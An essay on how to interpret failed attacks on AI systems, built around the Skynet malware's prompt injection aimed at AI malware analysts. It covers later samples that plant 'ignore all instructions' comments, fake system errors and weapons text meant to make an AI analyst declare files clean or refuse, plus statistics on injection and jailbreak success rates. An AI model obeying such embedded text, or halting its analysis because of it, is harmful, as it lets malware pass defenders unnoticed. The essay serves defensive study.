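# What a single failed real-world attack tells us about robustness

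## Robustness, attacks and what counts as a failure

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. A recurring question in the field is what to make of an attack that fails. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a real malicious program containing text addressed to any AI model that might analyse it. The text told the model to drop its task and report that the file was clean, but it failed against both models the company tried. Breaker Rolfe (2025) covered the case for the trade press with the words "Malware Tries and Fails" in the heading. The heading is accurate, but whether the failure is also evidence that AI malware analysts are robust depends on what "robust" means and on how hard the attacker tried.

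### The basic terms

A detector is a system that labels inputs. The AI analyst is one, and so is a spam filter, which labels each email as spam or legitimate. Evasion means changing an input so that a detector mislabels it. A spammer attempts evasion by writing "vi@gra" in the hope that the filter has learned only the usual spelling.

The malicious program's author tried prompt injection, which means placing text worded as an instruction in material that a language model reads. Prompt injection also appears on web pages, where a hidden line may tell any AI assistant that summarises the page to recommend the owner's business. It can work because the model receives the developer's instructions and the untrusted material joined together as one text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, includes this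 weakness in its definition of prompt injection.

Robustness is how well a system behaves correctly under every attack that a stated threat model allows, including those not yet seen. A spam filter is not robust if it blocks all of last year's tricks but lets through a new one that any spammer could use.

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. One for a spam filter might describe a sender who wants an advertisement delivered, knows which filter the recipient uses, cannot look inside it, and can send up to ten thousand test messages. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. The threat model also determines what counts as a successful attack. In malware detection, for example, the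 defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, so an attack that makes a harmless program look malicious may not count.

Carlini and colleagues give a common way of writing robustness as a formula:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is an ordinary input and *y* its correct label. The attacker submits an altered version, *x′*, which may differ from *x* by less than a distance *ε*, and *L* is the penalty for the system's answer *f(x′)* when the right answer is *y*. The outer symbol takes an average over ordinary inputs. The important part is the "max" inside it, which picks out, for each input, the worst result that any permitted alteration could produce. (For malware a cap on distance makes less sense, as the paper points out: the altered program only has to go on working as malware.)

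A failed attack shows that *L* is low at one *x′*. This gives only a lower bound on the maximum, which could be far higher. It is easy to estimate an average from a few hundred or a few thousand samples, but not a maximum, so Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", meaning that the defender has to show that no attack works. Their example is a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker does not have to search at random.

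Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. If 3 of 100 doctored spam messages reach the inbox, the rate is 3%. The rate can change a lot depending on whether attempts or test cases are counted. Suppose a tester tries two tricks on each of 100 messages, and each trick gets a different half of the messages through. The rate is 50% by attempt but 100% by message, since some trick works for every message. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, recommends counting by image, using the best attack for each one.

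An attack can fail because the defence stopped it or because the attacker carried it out badly. Carlini and colleagues warn researchers that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how someone applied them. Such an attack would also have failed against a weak defence, and possibly against none. Check Point Research judged the text in its malware file "probably not close to working", so a good part of the explanation lies with the attacker.

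### Robustness and current risk

A report that an attack failed might support the claim that the system is robust, or the claim that current risk is low, meaning that the attacks people are likely to make now will do little harm. Vassilev and colleagues define risk by how far a possible event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be, so risk depends on both the attackers and the system. Robustness depends on the attackers only through the threat model, which lists what they could do, regardless of whether they are likely to do it.

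An attack can show that a model is not robust without much changing the risk its operator faces. Some attacks on network intrusion detectors use the model's gradients, which are calculations from its internals of how small changes to an input would shift its answer. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that a real intruder has no access to a deployed model's gradients, and that outsiders are not supposed to be able to query such detectors at all. It also repeats an earlier observation by the security researcher Giovanni Apruzzese and his co-authors that there is no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. A researcher who breaks one of these detectors with gradients has therefore shown that it is not robust under a threat model that allows them, but the operator's risk over the next month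 is hardly any different.

Real attackers tend to use simpler methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, examined samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. As Vassilev and colleagues summarise the study, 100 of these 4,600 samples turned out to be adversarial. Attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which required no optimisation but was enough to make the detector send the pages to human analysts instead of classifying them automatically. Low skill among attackers therefore does not by itself mean low risk.

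Prompt injection looked similar in early 2026. *AI threats in the wild* (Google, 2026) reports a search of a public archive that takes in two to three billion web pages a month. The search found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, notices meant to keep AI systems away, and a small number of malicious injections, most of them crude. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) also concludes that such interference is already present on the web. If most real attempts are crude, the failure of a crude attempt is fair evidence about current risk, at least for the system it was tried on. It is very weak evidence about robustness, because the threat model for an AI analyst would surely include attackers who write better injections.

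Evidence about current risk also goes out of date. Google counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because more capable AI systems are more valuable targets and attackers are using AI agents to lower their costs. Gavish (2026), writing from the defending side in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that defending against these attacks takes ongoing work rather than a one-time fix.

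Researchers disagree about how much robustness should matter to someone running a real system. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published "real-world" attacks, most of them from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. Some would not have served any plausible attacker's aims. In others, academics attacked a live product without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to attack it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues, more mildly, that anyone who studies a set of attack rules and cites security as the reason should give at least one realistic case that motivates it.

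This argument has considerable merit, and Carlini and colleagues concede part of it. They write that where an attack is very unlikely and an error would do little harm, a defence may not be worth even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. This can sometimes justify accepting a system because its current risk is low, but it does not turn evidence of low risk into evidence of robustness. An operator who relies on this argument should claim only that current risk is low.

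### Static and adaptive tests

A static evaluation tests a defence against a fixed set of attacks prepared without regard to that defence. For example, a tester might run a folder of last year's spam through a spam filter and find that it blocks 99% of the messages. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the particular defence, usually over many attempts. A spammer with an account behind the same filter can see which messages arrive, so he can keep rewording a blocked message and resending it until a version gets through. Someone who saw only one of his early attempts could truthfully report that the attack failed, even though he went on to beat the filter.

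Something like this happened to spam filters in the early 2000s. Most filters then were "Bayesian", meaning they learned from past mail how strongly each word indicated spam or legitimate email, and combined the evidence from all the words in a message. Graham (2003), a programmer who had done much to promote the method, noted in *So Far, So Good* that spam written to get past such filters had begun to appear. He wrote that "so far these tricks aren't working" and that his own filter was still catching over 99.7% of spam.

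Spammers often padded messages with random words. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a test of this trick that Graham-Cumming had presented two years earlier, using his own filter, POPFile. With random words and no feedback, 0.04% of the doctored messages got through. He then sent 10,000 messages to a single user, this time with a remote image that let the sender know a message had arrived when the recipient's mail program loaded it. From the results he worked out a small set of words that would get spam past the filter. He considered the attack impractical, and blocking remote images stopped it. Still, feedback had turned a failed attack into a successful one, and a report on the first test alone would have made the filter look almost impregnable.

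Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured the effect more carefully. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters give each word a weight, positive if it suggests spam and negative if it suggests legitimate mail, and block a message if its total weight passes a threshold, but they differ in how training sets the weights. An attacker can bring any message under the threshold by adding enough words with negative weights, so what matters in practice is how many words he needs and how he finds them. With query access, meaning he can submit inputs and see the system's answer, he can start from a message that only just counts as spam and test which single words get it past the filter.

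| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes filter: words added (test messages) | Maximum entropy filter: words added (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by querying | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best words found by querying | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. It omits random dictionary words because they made messages look more like spam, so that version of the attack failed completely. Guessing the words slightly better, still without any feedback, made the attack work. The failure with random words was therefore almost no evidence about whether the most similar attack would succeed.

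The comparison between the filters also shows a problem with static testing. The maximum entropy filter did better on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam at the same false alarm rate. It also withstood slightly more of the best words chosen without feedback. But it was much weaker against an attacker with query access, because it gave some words very large weights and the attacker could find those words. Whether an attacker could realistically send 69,000 test messages depends on the threat model. Lowd and Meek think that 100,000 would be reasonable for getting ten million emails delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only a thousand accounts.

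Lowd and Meek found that retraining the filters on doctored messages was an effective remedy. The words found by querying had reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 99.9%, depending on the filter and the method, and retraining brought the filters back to within about 1.5% of their original performance. But Lowd and Meek report no new search for words against the retrained filters. They say they "assume (and hope!)" that a defender can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with knowledge of that defence, so by its standard the retrained filters need a new test. The recovery is therefore a static result, and it is encouraging only as long as spammers keep using their old lists.

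Carlini and colleagues regard surviving non-adaptive attacks as necessary but of very limited use as evidence. That is right for robustness but too harsh for current risk, since plenty of real attackers reuse old tricks, and a filter that could not stop last year's spam would perform badly today. Results from non-adaptive attacks are misleading when offered as proof of robustness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found this to be common among defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero before adaptive attacks broke them.

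Other kinds of evidence can be considered alongside a single failed attack. Probability theory limits what anyone can infer from one failed attack, or from a long run of them. Records of observed attacks show what real attackers do, but only when someone noticed and reported it. Tests with fixed and adaptive attacks put very different pressure on the same defence. Experiments on detectors that attackers can query measure how much the feedback helps them, and open contests let large numbers of people attack live systems.

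## Malware that tried to persuade an AI analyst

Working out what a malicious program does from its compiled code is slow and repetitive, so malware analysts took an early interest in language models. The simplest systems extract text or code from a suspicious file and send it to a model to explain or classify. In others, the model operates the analyst's tools through a standard connection called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Check Point Research notes that some of these systems let the model run commands on a computer. All of these systems give the model material that the attacker wrote, so a malware author who expects this can put a message to the model in the file.

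### The Skynet sample

Check Point Research got the program from VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus engines and shares them with security researchers. Someone in the Netherlands had anonymously uploaded it in early June 2025. Judging by text inside it, its author called it Skynet. The program looked for signs that it was running in a virtual machine, where analysts usually study malware. It also tried to read several files, including a private login key, and set up a connection through the anonymity network Tor. But it was half finished. It prepared resources that it never used, and it printed the data it collected to the screen instead of sending it to anyone. Check Point Research came close to calling it a proof of concept.

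The message was a few sentences of misspelled English. It told the model to forget all earlier instructions, to act as a calculator on the next code sample only, and, if it understood, to reply that it had detected no malware. This is a strange way to ask for a false verdict, because the reply would only have confirmed that the model understood, and an analyst who submits one file has no next sample for the model to work on.

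Check Point Research first made sure that its model could do no damage, then had OpenAI's o3 examine the code. The model continued its analysis and did not print the requested phrase. An identical test with GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, had a similar result. The report does not give the number of runs. A language model can respond differently to the same input on different runs, so one run with each model would be much weaker evidence than fifty.

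Skynet is usually described as an in-the-wild attack, meaning one that a real actor made or released outside a research test. That may well be right, but the failure happened when the researchers ran the file on their own system. The report mentions no victim and no security product that the program had encountered. Running the file themselves let the researchers know exactly which text went to which model, whereas a company whose scanner blocks a malicious file may never learn whether a message inside it made any difference. But the attacker was not there to see his message fail and try another.

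### Possible reasons for the failure

At least five explanations fit the result, and several of them could be true at once.

| Possible explanation | What the report offers | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The wording was weak | The researchers thought so, but report trying no other wording | A better message in the same program |
| The author had another target in mind | Nothing, because nobody knows which AI tool he expected | The same program on the AI tools in use when he wrote it |
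| The models resist such instructions | Two models from one company ignored this message | A range of messages, including some that work on other models |
| The setup helped the models | Nothing, because both models had the same test | The same models in a simpler system |
| The author was not serious | An unfinished program, and speculation about his motives | Evidence about the author, such as later versions |

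The report doesn't show which of these explanations is right, mainly because it has nothing to compare the result with. A message that had already worked on another model would have been especially useful, because o3 ignoring it too would have been a sign that o3 was resistant. The wording of the malware's message may have been so poor that almost any model would have ignored it.

A sixth possibility is that the model never read the message, since a model that explores a program with tools may read only part of its text. Check Point's blog post on the case, *AI Evasion*, rules this out for at least one run, in which the model flagged the file as malicious and added that the file was attempting a prompt injection. That the model identified the message's purpose is some evidence of resistance, but it is weak evidence, because a message that opens by telling the reader to ignore all previous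 instructions is about the easiest kind to identify.

The trade publication The Stack tried the same message on consumer chatbots and got a different result. ChatGPT 4o and Perplexity's Sonar replied with the requested phrase, while Anthropic's Claude declined to act as a calculator. But a person who types an instruction into a chatbot is its user, so a chatbot that complies has not fallen for a prompt injection. The Stack also does not report giving the chatbots the malicious program to judge.

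The two sets of tests also differ in model and setup. Neither Check Point Research nor The Stack reports giving ChatGPT 4o the whole program or typing the message alone to o3, so either difference could account for the results. The setup probably explains a good part of it, because a message stored as text in the middle of a program is easier to recognize as part of that program than the same message alone in a chat window. The Stack also reports that the message consistently failed in "higher-end production environments with rudimentary checking". This fits the same explanation, but The Stack does not name the environments or give the number of attempts.

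The evidence on whether the author was serious is mixed. He encrypted most of the program's text and wrote six separate checks for virtual machines, which is a lot of work for a joke. But The Stack reports that he stored the message under a variable name containing a profanity aimed at AI, which would fit a protest or a prank as well as an attack. The message was not the only clumsy part of the program, since Check Point Research also found flaws in the functions he had added to confuse anyone reading the code.

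A file's presence on VirusTotal doesn't show that it was released as malware either, because people upload all sorts of things there. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gathered 405 samples of AI-related malware from VirusTotal and other sources. Its criteria were broad enough to include cryptocurrency miners that merely had "ChatGPT" in their file names, so it then searched records from real computers to measure how common the samples were in practice. Check Point Research reports no such search for Skynet. If Skynet was an experiment that its author never meant to release, its failure provides little evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

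### Broader claims about the result

Check Point Research worded its finding carefully, writing that the attack "fails against some LLMs" (large language models) and did not work "on our setup". The company's blog post leaves out "some" and says in its summary that the evasion attempt "did not succeed". It later describes the test system and calls the technique ineffective "in this case", so anyone who reads the whole post will understand that the result is limited to that test.

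The press went further. In a heading, Tech Monitor claimed that "current AI models resist" Skynet's attempts. The article under it limits the claim to this particular injection, but still refers to frontier models "including" o3 and GPT-4.1, although those were the only two tested. TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way to tell AI-based detection methods to ignore it* describes the test as a way to see whether the injection would succeed "in a real-world scenario". Researchers ran the test on their security company's own analysis system, after they had already found the message and expected it to fail.

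Tech Monitor also made the attack look more impressive than it was. It credited the message with "a sophisticated understanding of AI model processing", whereas Check Point Research thought its author still had a lot to learn about writing prompts. Withstanding a poor attack is weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding a sophisticated one. Someone who read only the press version would believe that AI models in general had withstood a skilled attack in realistic conditions, and none of that is in the original report.

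Hendrik de Bruin, who heads a security consulting unit at Check Point, told The Stack he thought most language models used for detection "should have adequate guardrails" against such attacks. That may have been a reasonable expectation in 2025, but the company's test of two models could not confirm it.

### Earlier and later samples

Skynet may have been the first documented case, but it was probably not the first sample. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, written for Cisco's threat research group Talos, Fetterman (2026) traces the technique through four malware families. Talos collected 84 samples from these families between January 2025 and July 2026. Fetterman considers FRUITSHELL the first malware of this kind. This simple script gives an attacker remote control of a computer and has a two-line comment at the top for AI readers. The comment claims that the file needs no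 analysis because it only generates prime numbers, but the script contains no code for this. The computer skips the comment when it runs the script, so the comment can only affect a person or program that reads the file.

Over the next 15 months Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. None of these scripts was a version of FRUITSHELL. Copying the comment would have been easy because FRUITSHELL is publicly available (Assured, 2025). One of the scripts' users had some experience, since the comment also appears in ROZESHELL, which Fetterman describes as an advanced collection of scripts.

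The copying is better evidence about current risk than about whether the comment works. It shows that several attackers expect AI to examine their files and will reuse an available message. It doesn't show that the comment works, because malware authors seldom find out how a security company's AI analyst responded to their file, and a comment is so easy to add that an author might include it even for a small chance of helping.

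Talos also tested how well such messages work, and the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. This is a rate per test run, not the share of malicious files that get past AI analysts. It depends on which models Talos used and how the test presented the samples to them, and a company running other scanners alongside its model would presumably miss fewer files. Still, 35% is high for an attack that may take only a line or two of text.

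Cadieux (2026) writes in *Making sure the checks get printed*, a Talos newsletter from the same day, that "these" techniques sway the verdict only about 35% of the time, which sounds like an average over all of them. Fetterman gives that figure as the rate for the best techniques, so the others presumably did worse. The best rate is more relevant to robustness, though it covers only the techniques that Talos tested.

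The Talos figure also illustrates how little two failures can prove. Suppose a message works in 35% of runs, and researchers try it once on each of two models. If the runs are independent, both will fail about 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65). A message that never works would always fail both times, so two failures are only about 2.4 times as likely with a useless message as with one that works 35% of the time. Skynet's message may well have been useless, but the main reason to think so is its wording.

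### Whether defenders can always find the message

Fetterman argues that the message must be in plain text and is "therefore always detectable". A language model can only follow an instruction it can read, and a program that searches for such instructions can read it too. Cadieux recommends that defenders treat commands addressed to analysis systems as a sign that a file is suspicious. An ordinary program has little reason to contain a message telling an AI that it is harmless, so the message can expose the malware, as it did when Check Point's model reported the one in Skynet.

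A search of the original file could miss an encrypted message. Skynet's author encrypted most of his program's text, and an author could do the same with the message, which an AI analyst with the right tools might decrypt and read. The defender could avoid this problem by searching the text just before it reaches the model, when the message has to be readable.

The way Talos collects samples makes it hard to judge how common hidden messages are. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the group's toolkit for finding malware that uses or targets AI. CAIRN searches records about programs, such as text extracted by other tools, behaviour in test environments and antivirus labels, without downloading or running the programs themselves. It has up to 24 search filters, one of which looks for text addressed to AI analysts. A collection made this way will mostly contain messages that a text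 search can find. It is a good source of examples, but it cannot rule out more carefully hidden messages.

A searcher also has to know what to look for. An exact search is enough to find copies of FRUITSHELL's comment, but attackers have also started to write messages that do not look like instructions, which are harder to write a search rule for.

### False errors and forced refusals

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware that contains 38 false system messages, including reports of expired credentials, insufficient memory, a full disk and repeated failures, and warnings about security flaws. The malware surrounds these messages with markers like those that analysis software uses to separate its own instructions from a file's contents. A model that treated the messages as signs of a broken session might stop work or cut its analysis short, even if no message claimed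 that the program was safe.

The program is also much more capable than Skynet. It can steal browser data and a copy of the Mac's password store, and it lets its operator run commands on the machine. SentinelLABS has high confidence that the program belongs to a group of malware aligned with North Korea. Its author is therefore much harder to dismiss as someone playing around.

SentinelLABS researchers examined the program without running it and described what the false messages appear to be for, but they published no test of whether the messages work on a model. The sample is evidence that a capable attacker thought the technique was worth trying, but it is not evidence either way about whether AI analysts withstand it.

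Someone uploaded the file on 22 May. When SentinelLABS published its findings in June 2026, none of the static scanners on VirusTotal detected the program, although Apple's built-in protection recognised that exact file. The missed detections are not evidence that the false messages worked, since a conventional scanner has no language model to mislead. They do show that text which defenders could in principle detect may go undetected for weeks if nobody is looking for it.

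Other attackers have tried to make the model refuse to continue. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, reports on spyware that opens with a long comment containing false system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. The comment appears intended to trigger the model's safety rules before the model reaches the malicious code. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes the same idea, in which an attacker benefits when an AI scanner refuses to help with a nuclear weapon. SentinelLABS also mentions that leaked code from the Shai-Hulud malware included a string meant to stop one product, Anthropic's Claude Code, from analysing it.

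These attacks succeed under different conditions from Skynet's. Check Point Research tested whether the models would abandon their task and print a false phrase. A model could pass that test every time and still stop reading at a passage about weapons, because its developers trained it to be cautious about that subject. Better safety training might make the problem worse if it taught the model to refuse whenever the subject came up.

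The harm a refusal does depends on the rest of the system. If the software sends every unfinished analysis to a person, the attacker causes only some delay and extra work. If it treats a missing verdict as a clean one, the malware evades detection without persuading the model of anything. To support a claim that an AI analyst is robust, the threat model would therefore have to include refusals and interrupted sessions as well as false verdicts.

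Fetterman and SentinelLABS both advise developers to treat everything inside a sample as evidence and never as instructions. SentinelLABS adds that developers should be prepared to keep hostile content away from the model entirely. This advice is sensible but hard to follow completely, because an AI analyst can't do its job without reading at least some of what the attacker wrote.

### What the first failure predicted

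In June 2025 Check Point Research expected attempts like Skynet to become more common and more sophisticated, and it was right. It based this forecast on the fact that someone had tried at all, and on how malware authors had responded to sandboxes, the isolated environments in which analysts run suspicious files. They had developed hundreds of ways to detect or escape them. The forecast would have been just as reasonable if Skynet's message had worked.

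Sixteen months after this attempt failed, the best techniques succeeded 35% of the time, so the failure was a poor predictor of how well later attempts would do. But that rate does not show that Check Point Research was wrong about its own test, or that o3 and GPT-4.1 were weak, because the later samples are different attacks and the AI analysts of 2026 use different models. Measuring how resistant the original two were would require running the later messages on the same April 2025 versions of o3 and GPT-4.1, in the same setup, enough times to establish a success rate.

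## What probability theory allows us to infer from failures

Check Point Research gave no success rate for Skynet's message, but readers can still work out how much one failed attack should change their opinion of a system's robustness. That depends mostly on how often the same attack would have failed against a weak system.

### The weight of one failure

Suppose an observer thinks that a system is either robust (*R*) or weak (*W*), and then sees an attack fail (*F*). Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a new probability for each possibility:

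$$P(R\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(F)},\qquad P(W\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid W)\,P(W)}{P(F)}$$

Both have *P(F)*, the overall chance of a failure, at the bottom, so dividing the first by the second removes it:

$$\frac{P(R\mid F)}{P(W\mid F)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(W)}\times\frac{P(F\mid R)}{P(F\mid W)}$$

The left side is the odds that the system is robust given the failure, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before the failure. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the failure if the system is robust divided by its probability if the system is weak.

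Suppose an observer starts at even odds that a system is robust, and a robust system would stop the attack 99.9% of the time. If the attack is so crude that even a weak system would stop it 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05. After the attack fails, the odds become 1.05 to 1, so the probability that the system is robust rises from 50% to about 51%. If a weak system would stop the attack only 10% of the time, the ratio is 0.999/0.10, or about 10, and the probability rises to about 91%.

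The observer saw an attack fail in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the power of the attack. About 46 independent failures of crude attacks would provide as much evidence of robustness as one failure of the strong attack.

A crude attack's failure is weak evidence of robustness because the observer should have expected it. If the probability of robustness was 50% beforehand, the attack had about a 97% chance of failing. A success would have been much more informative, cutting the probability of robustness to about 2%.

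Observers often don't know how strong an attack was. If an observer thinks the attack was equally likely to be crude or strong, they should expect a weak system to stop it 52.5% of the time, the average of 95% for crude attacks and 10% for strong ones. The failure then raises the probability of robustness to about 66%, but it also raises the probability that the attack was crude from 50% to about 64%. A bad attack and a good defence both make failure more likely, so a failure is some evidence for each. In Skynet's case, the researchers could read the message and thought it was poor, so the probability of robustness after its failure is close to 51%.

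The inference also depends on the starting odds. An observer who gives a system only a 10% chance of being robust should raise that to about 53% after the strong attack fails, but should barely change it after the crude one fails. A low starting estimate is reasonable for a new language-model defence because the defences Nasr and colleagues tested held up badly against adaptive attacks.

### Upper bounds when no attack has succeeded

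Another approach is to work out which success rates a run of failures leaves open. If an attack has probability *p* of success on each independent attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

After one failed attempt, the upper bound on the attack's success rate is 95%, at 95% confidence. An attack that works 19 times out of 20 still fails one time in 20, so we cannot rule it out at that confidence level after a single failure.

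| Failures, with no success | 95% upper bound on success rate | Rule of three (3/*n*) | Average estimate if all rates were equally plausible beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | No use | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 8.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The third column uses a shortcut that Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so taking logarithms of the equation above gives *np* ≈ 3, or *p* ≈ 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for more than 30 cases. Some surgeons were claiming that their operations had no deaths or even no complications.

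*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a new contrast agent, a substance that makes X-ray images clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in 167 patients. This doesn't show that the new agent is safer, because the upper bound on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, about 12 times the old agent's risk. A group of 167 patients given the old agent would also have had no reactions about 78% of the time.

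The same arithmetic applies to attacks. After 100 failures, the true success rate could still be 3%, and at that rate an attacker would have a 95% chance of at least one success in another 100 attempts. Even after 6,000 failed emails, the upper bound would be 0.05%, which is small for one email but matters to a service that receives millions.

The upper bound is not an estimate of the success rate. For that, a Bayesian starts with a prior, meaning a spread of belief over the possible rates before seeing the evidence. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, so its mean is one half. After one failure the density at each rate *p* becomes 2(1 − *p*), which makes high rates less plausible, and the new mean is

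$$\int_0^1 p\cdot 2(1-p)\,dp=\frac{1}{3}$$

More generally, the mean after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 2), as the last column of the table shows. Someone who knew nothing else and saw one attack fail would therefore give the next attempt a one-in-three chance of succeeding, and only about a 2% chance that the next 100 attempts would all fail.

The 95% bound and the 33% mean are answers to different questions, but both show how much one failure leaves open. Winkler and his co-authors add that the mean depends heavily on the prior. Statisticians also use a supposedly neutral prior that puts more weight near 0 and 100%, which gives a mean of 25% after one failure. Other supposedly neutral priors give means arbitrarily close to zero.

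They recommend using real knowledge instead. In the contrast example, they centred their prior on the old agent's known risk, and the upper 95% point was 0.11%, far below 1.8%. For a message aimed at an AI malware analyst, an observer could start from the 35% success rate that Fetterman reported for the best techniques. If the observer gave that rate the weight of ten earlier attempts, one failure would lower it to about 32%. This is more sensible than starting from ignorance, provided the new message and system resemble those Talos tested. For a message as poor as Skynet's, the starting rate should be much lower.

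Using the upper bound as the estimate can also mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives. Cautiously setting the test's false alarm rate at the upper bound of 3/13,000 gives her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. The best estimate of the false alarm rate gives 5.3%, so the cautious figure understates her risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that combining several upper bounds compounds their pessimism. If an attacker must beat two defences and the operator multiplies their upper bounds, the product is no longer a 95% bound.

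### Attempts that are not alike

All these calculations rest on assumptions that real attacks often break: that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, that the next attempt will resemble the earlier ones, and that the record would show any success.

Copies are the simplest case. If a model ignored FRUITSHELL's comment in all ten scripts that contain it, the formula for ten failures would give a bound of 26%. But these would be ten trials of the same comment, and we could infer almost nothing from them about a different comment.

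One failure also does not show whether the same message will fail next time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks (2026)* examined jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. It tested models by sending them identical requests repeatedly, and found that one refusal did not rule out a harmful answer later.

The measured success rate depended on how the answers were judged. It was 100% under a check that only looked for phrases of refusal, 50% when another language model assessed the answers, and 42% in an informal reading by the researchers. They leave open whether some of the extra successes were incoherent answers wrongly counted as successes. Still, the gap between 100% and 42% is a good reason to find out what counted as a failure before putting any count into a formula.

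*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models (2026)*, a test of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, reduced this problem by having every apparent success judged a second time. This removes false successes but cannot recover real ones that the first judge recorded as failures. Missed successes are the more serious error for a claim of robustness.

Attackers also differ in skill, so a low average success rate doesn't show that skilled attackers rarely succeed. Suppose 99% of attackers are careless and succeed 0.1% of the time, while 1% are skilled and succeed half the time. The average success rate is about 0.6%, so 100 attacks by randomly chosen attackers will all fail about 55% of the time. The 3% bound would then be correct for the average attacker, even though a skilled one would succeed half the time. An operator who wants to know about skilled attackers needs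 failures by skilled attackers, and many careless attempts are a poor substitute.

The next attack may also occur under different conditions. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the attack's success rate there. In a system with a graphical interface and extended reasoning turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. The 200 failures were good evidence about the coding environment but didn't show how often attacks on the same model would succeed in the other system.

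### Success over repeated attempts

An attacker who can try again needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Real success rates also rise with repeated attempts, but they usually don't follow this formula.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a test by the security company Gray Swan. Strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, independent of the others, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The system therefore held up better than this calculation predicts, but although it stopped more than 95% of single attempts, an attacker with 100 attempts still succeeded most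 of the time.

The gap probably exists because some requests are much harder for the attacker than others. If half of all harmful requests have a 10% chance of getting through on each attempt and the other half have a 0.01% chance, the average success rate on the first attempt is about 5%. After 100 attempts, nearly all of the easy half have got through but only 1% of the hard half, so the overall success rate is about 50%. After 10,000 attempts it is about 82%. Most of the later growth comes from requests that would have looked safe after 100 failures.

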